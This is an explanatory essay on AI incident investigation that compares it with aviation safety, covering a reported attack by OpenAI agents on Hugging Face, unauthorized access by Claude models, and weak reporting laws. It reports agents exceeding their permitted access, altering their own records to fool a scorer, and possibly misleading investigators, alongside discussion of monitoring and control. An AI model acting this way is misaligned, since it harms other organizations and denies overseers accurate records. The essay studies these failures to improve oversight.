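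There were warnings before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. In late June, agents gained administrator access to an internal system. Either OpenAI's staff noticed these near misses at the time and did too little about them, or their monitoring was too weak to catch them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that OpenAI took at least a week to realize its own models were behind the attack. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

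Anthropic had missed failures too. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had set up the test incorrectly.

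There are plenty of near misses to learn from. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Making sure that developers see the ones that matter is harder.

Some of OpenAI's agents altered the records of what they had done, which an aircraft can't do to its flight recorder. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. All were small, obvious experiments, and where the agents explained themselves, the aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. The investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler changes.

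They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

The agents' written reasoning, which they made little effort to disguise, helped the attack's investigators most. A commenter on Byrnes's essay fears that developers will try to save energy by switching to models that don't reason in language. Investigators of a similar attack would then have much less evidence.

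### Safe because they are weak

Every AI failure so far has been survivable, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but this doesn't show that developers have learned to control their models.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's case that its models, as of July, posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

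Baltimore's Key Bridge was safer when the ships passing under it were small. Similarly, if AI models are safe mainly because they are weak, their safety record will become less reassuring as they become more capable.

In November, METR researchers found that the abilities models need for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for this kind of ability. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Such a threshold is of little use as an early warning if people disagree afterwards about whether models have crossed it.

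Each new model is in effect a changed design, so developers have to judge how much the record of earlier versions still applies, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newest models, partly because of the company's experience with earlier ones. It also lists reasons for doubt, including that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

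Experience with earlier models provides real but limited evidence about the next one. Ten earlier models without a fault would justify only 11-in-12 confidence that the next model also lacks it, by the reasoning that Littlewood and Strigini applied to software. Anthropic would also have to know that the earlier models lacked the fault, and hidden misalignment is the kind of fault it could have missed.

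Boeing could at least give the FAA a list of 201 significant changes, and an engineer who asked the right questions could have worked out what depended on each one. An AI developer can list its changes to the training data and methods, but nobody can yet reliably trace how each one affected the model. To find out, the developer has to retest the whole model, and the tests may miss whatever is new about it, as OpenAI's did with its persistent model.

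### Who investigates, and on whose terms?

American law may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines laws in California, New York and Illinois, which all define a reportable "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

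Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might not meet all those requirements. The August findings about altered records make it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, although their target was the scorer. The requirement about catastrophe would still be hard to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often can't judge whether an incident reveals a higher risk until they have the information a report is supposed to provide. Even when the laws apply, they require little more than a date and a brief summary. Pilots' near-miss reports are useful because pilots can file them before anyone has been hurt or knows how serious the hazard is.

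The outside investigation of the attack also differed from an NTSB investigation:

| | Airline crash in the United States | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether outsiders investigate? | The law | OpenAI |
| Who sets the scope? | The NTSB | OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators |
| How do investigators get evidence? | They can demand it, and operators must preserve it | They asked OpenAI for it |
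| How long do they have? | Usually a year or more | Six days on site |
| Who can remove material from the report? | The NTSB decides what to publish | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, and they praised its staff for being helpful. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts and invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. But they could not run the main model. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The investigators could therefore establish much of what happened, but they could not check OpenAI's explanation for it or the fixes. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published its own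 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance.

METR had described a fuller investigation in July, in which outsiders would run the models, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. This would be the closest thing in AI to testing the Comet in the water tank. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

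METR's reviews of Anthropic also depended on the company's terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it removed nothing from it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave METR much more access but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, especially if faster progress is dangerous, but readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

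Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Arnold and Llerena called in September for a federal body modelled on the NTSB. It would have the power to demand documents and testimony, and could bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, it would investigate only after clearly defined events and keep certain information confidential. They noted that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face attack had done so with OpenAI's consent.

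An investigator of this kind would help with diagnosis, but someone must also be able to act on the findings, as the FAA can by grounding an aircraft. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. The bill would also require companies to report incidents.

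In November, members of both parties proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, but the board could not compel companies to give it evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025. If Congress creates a new board without that power, AI companies will still decide what evidence to give it.
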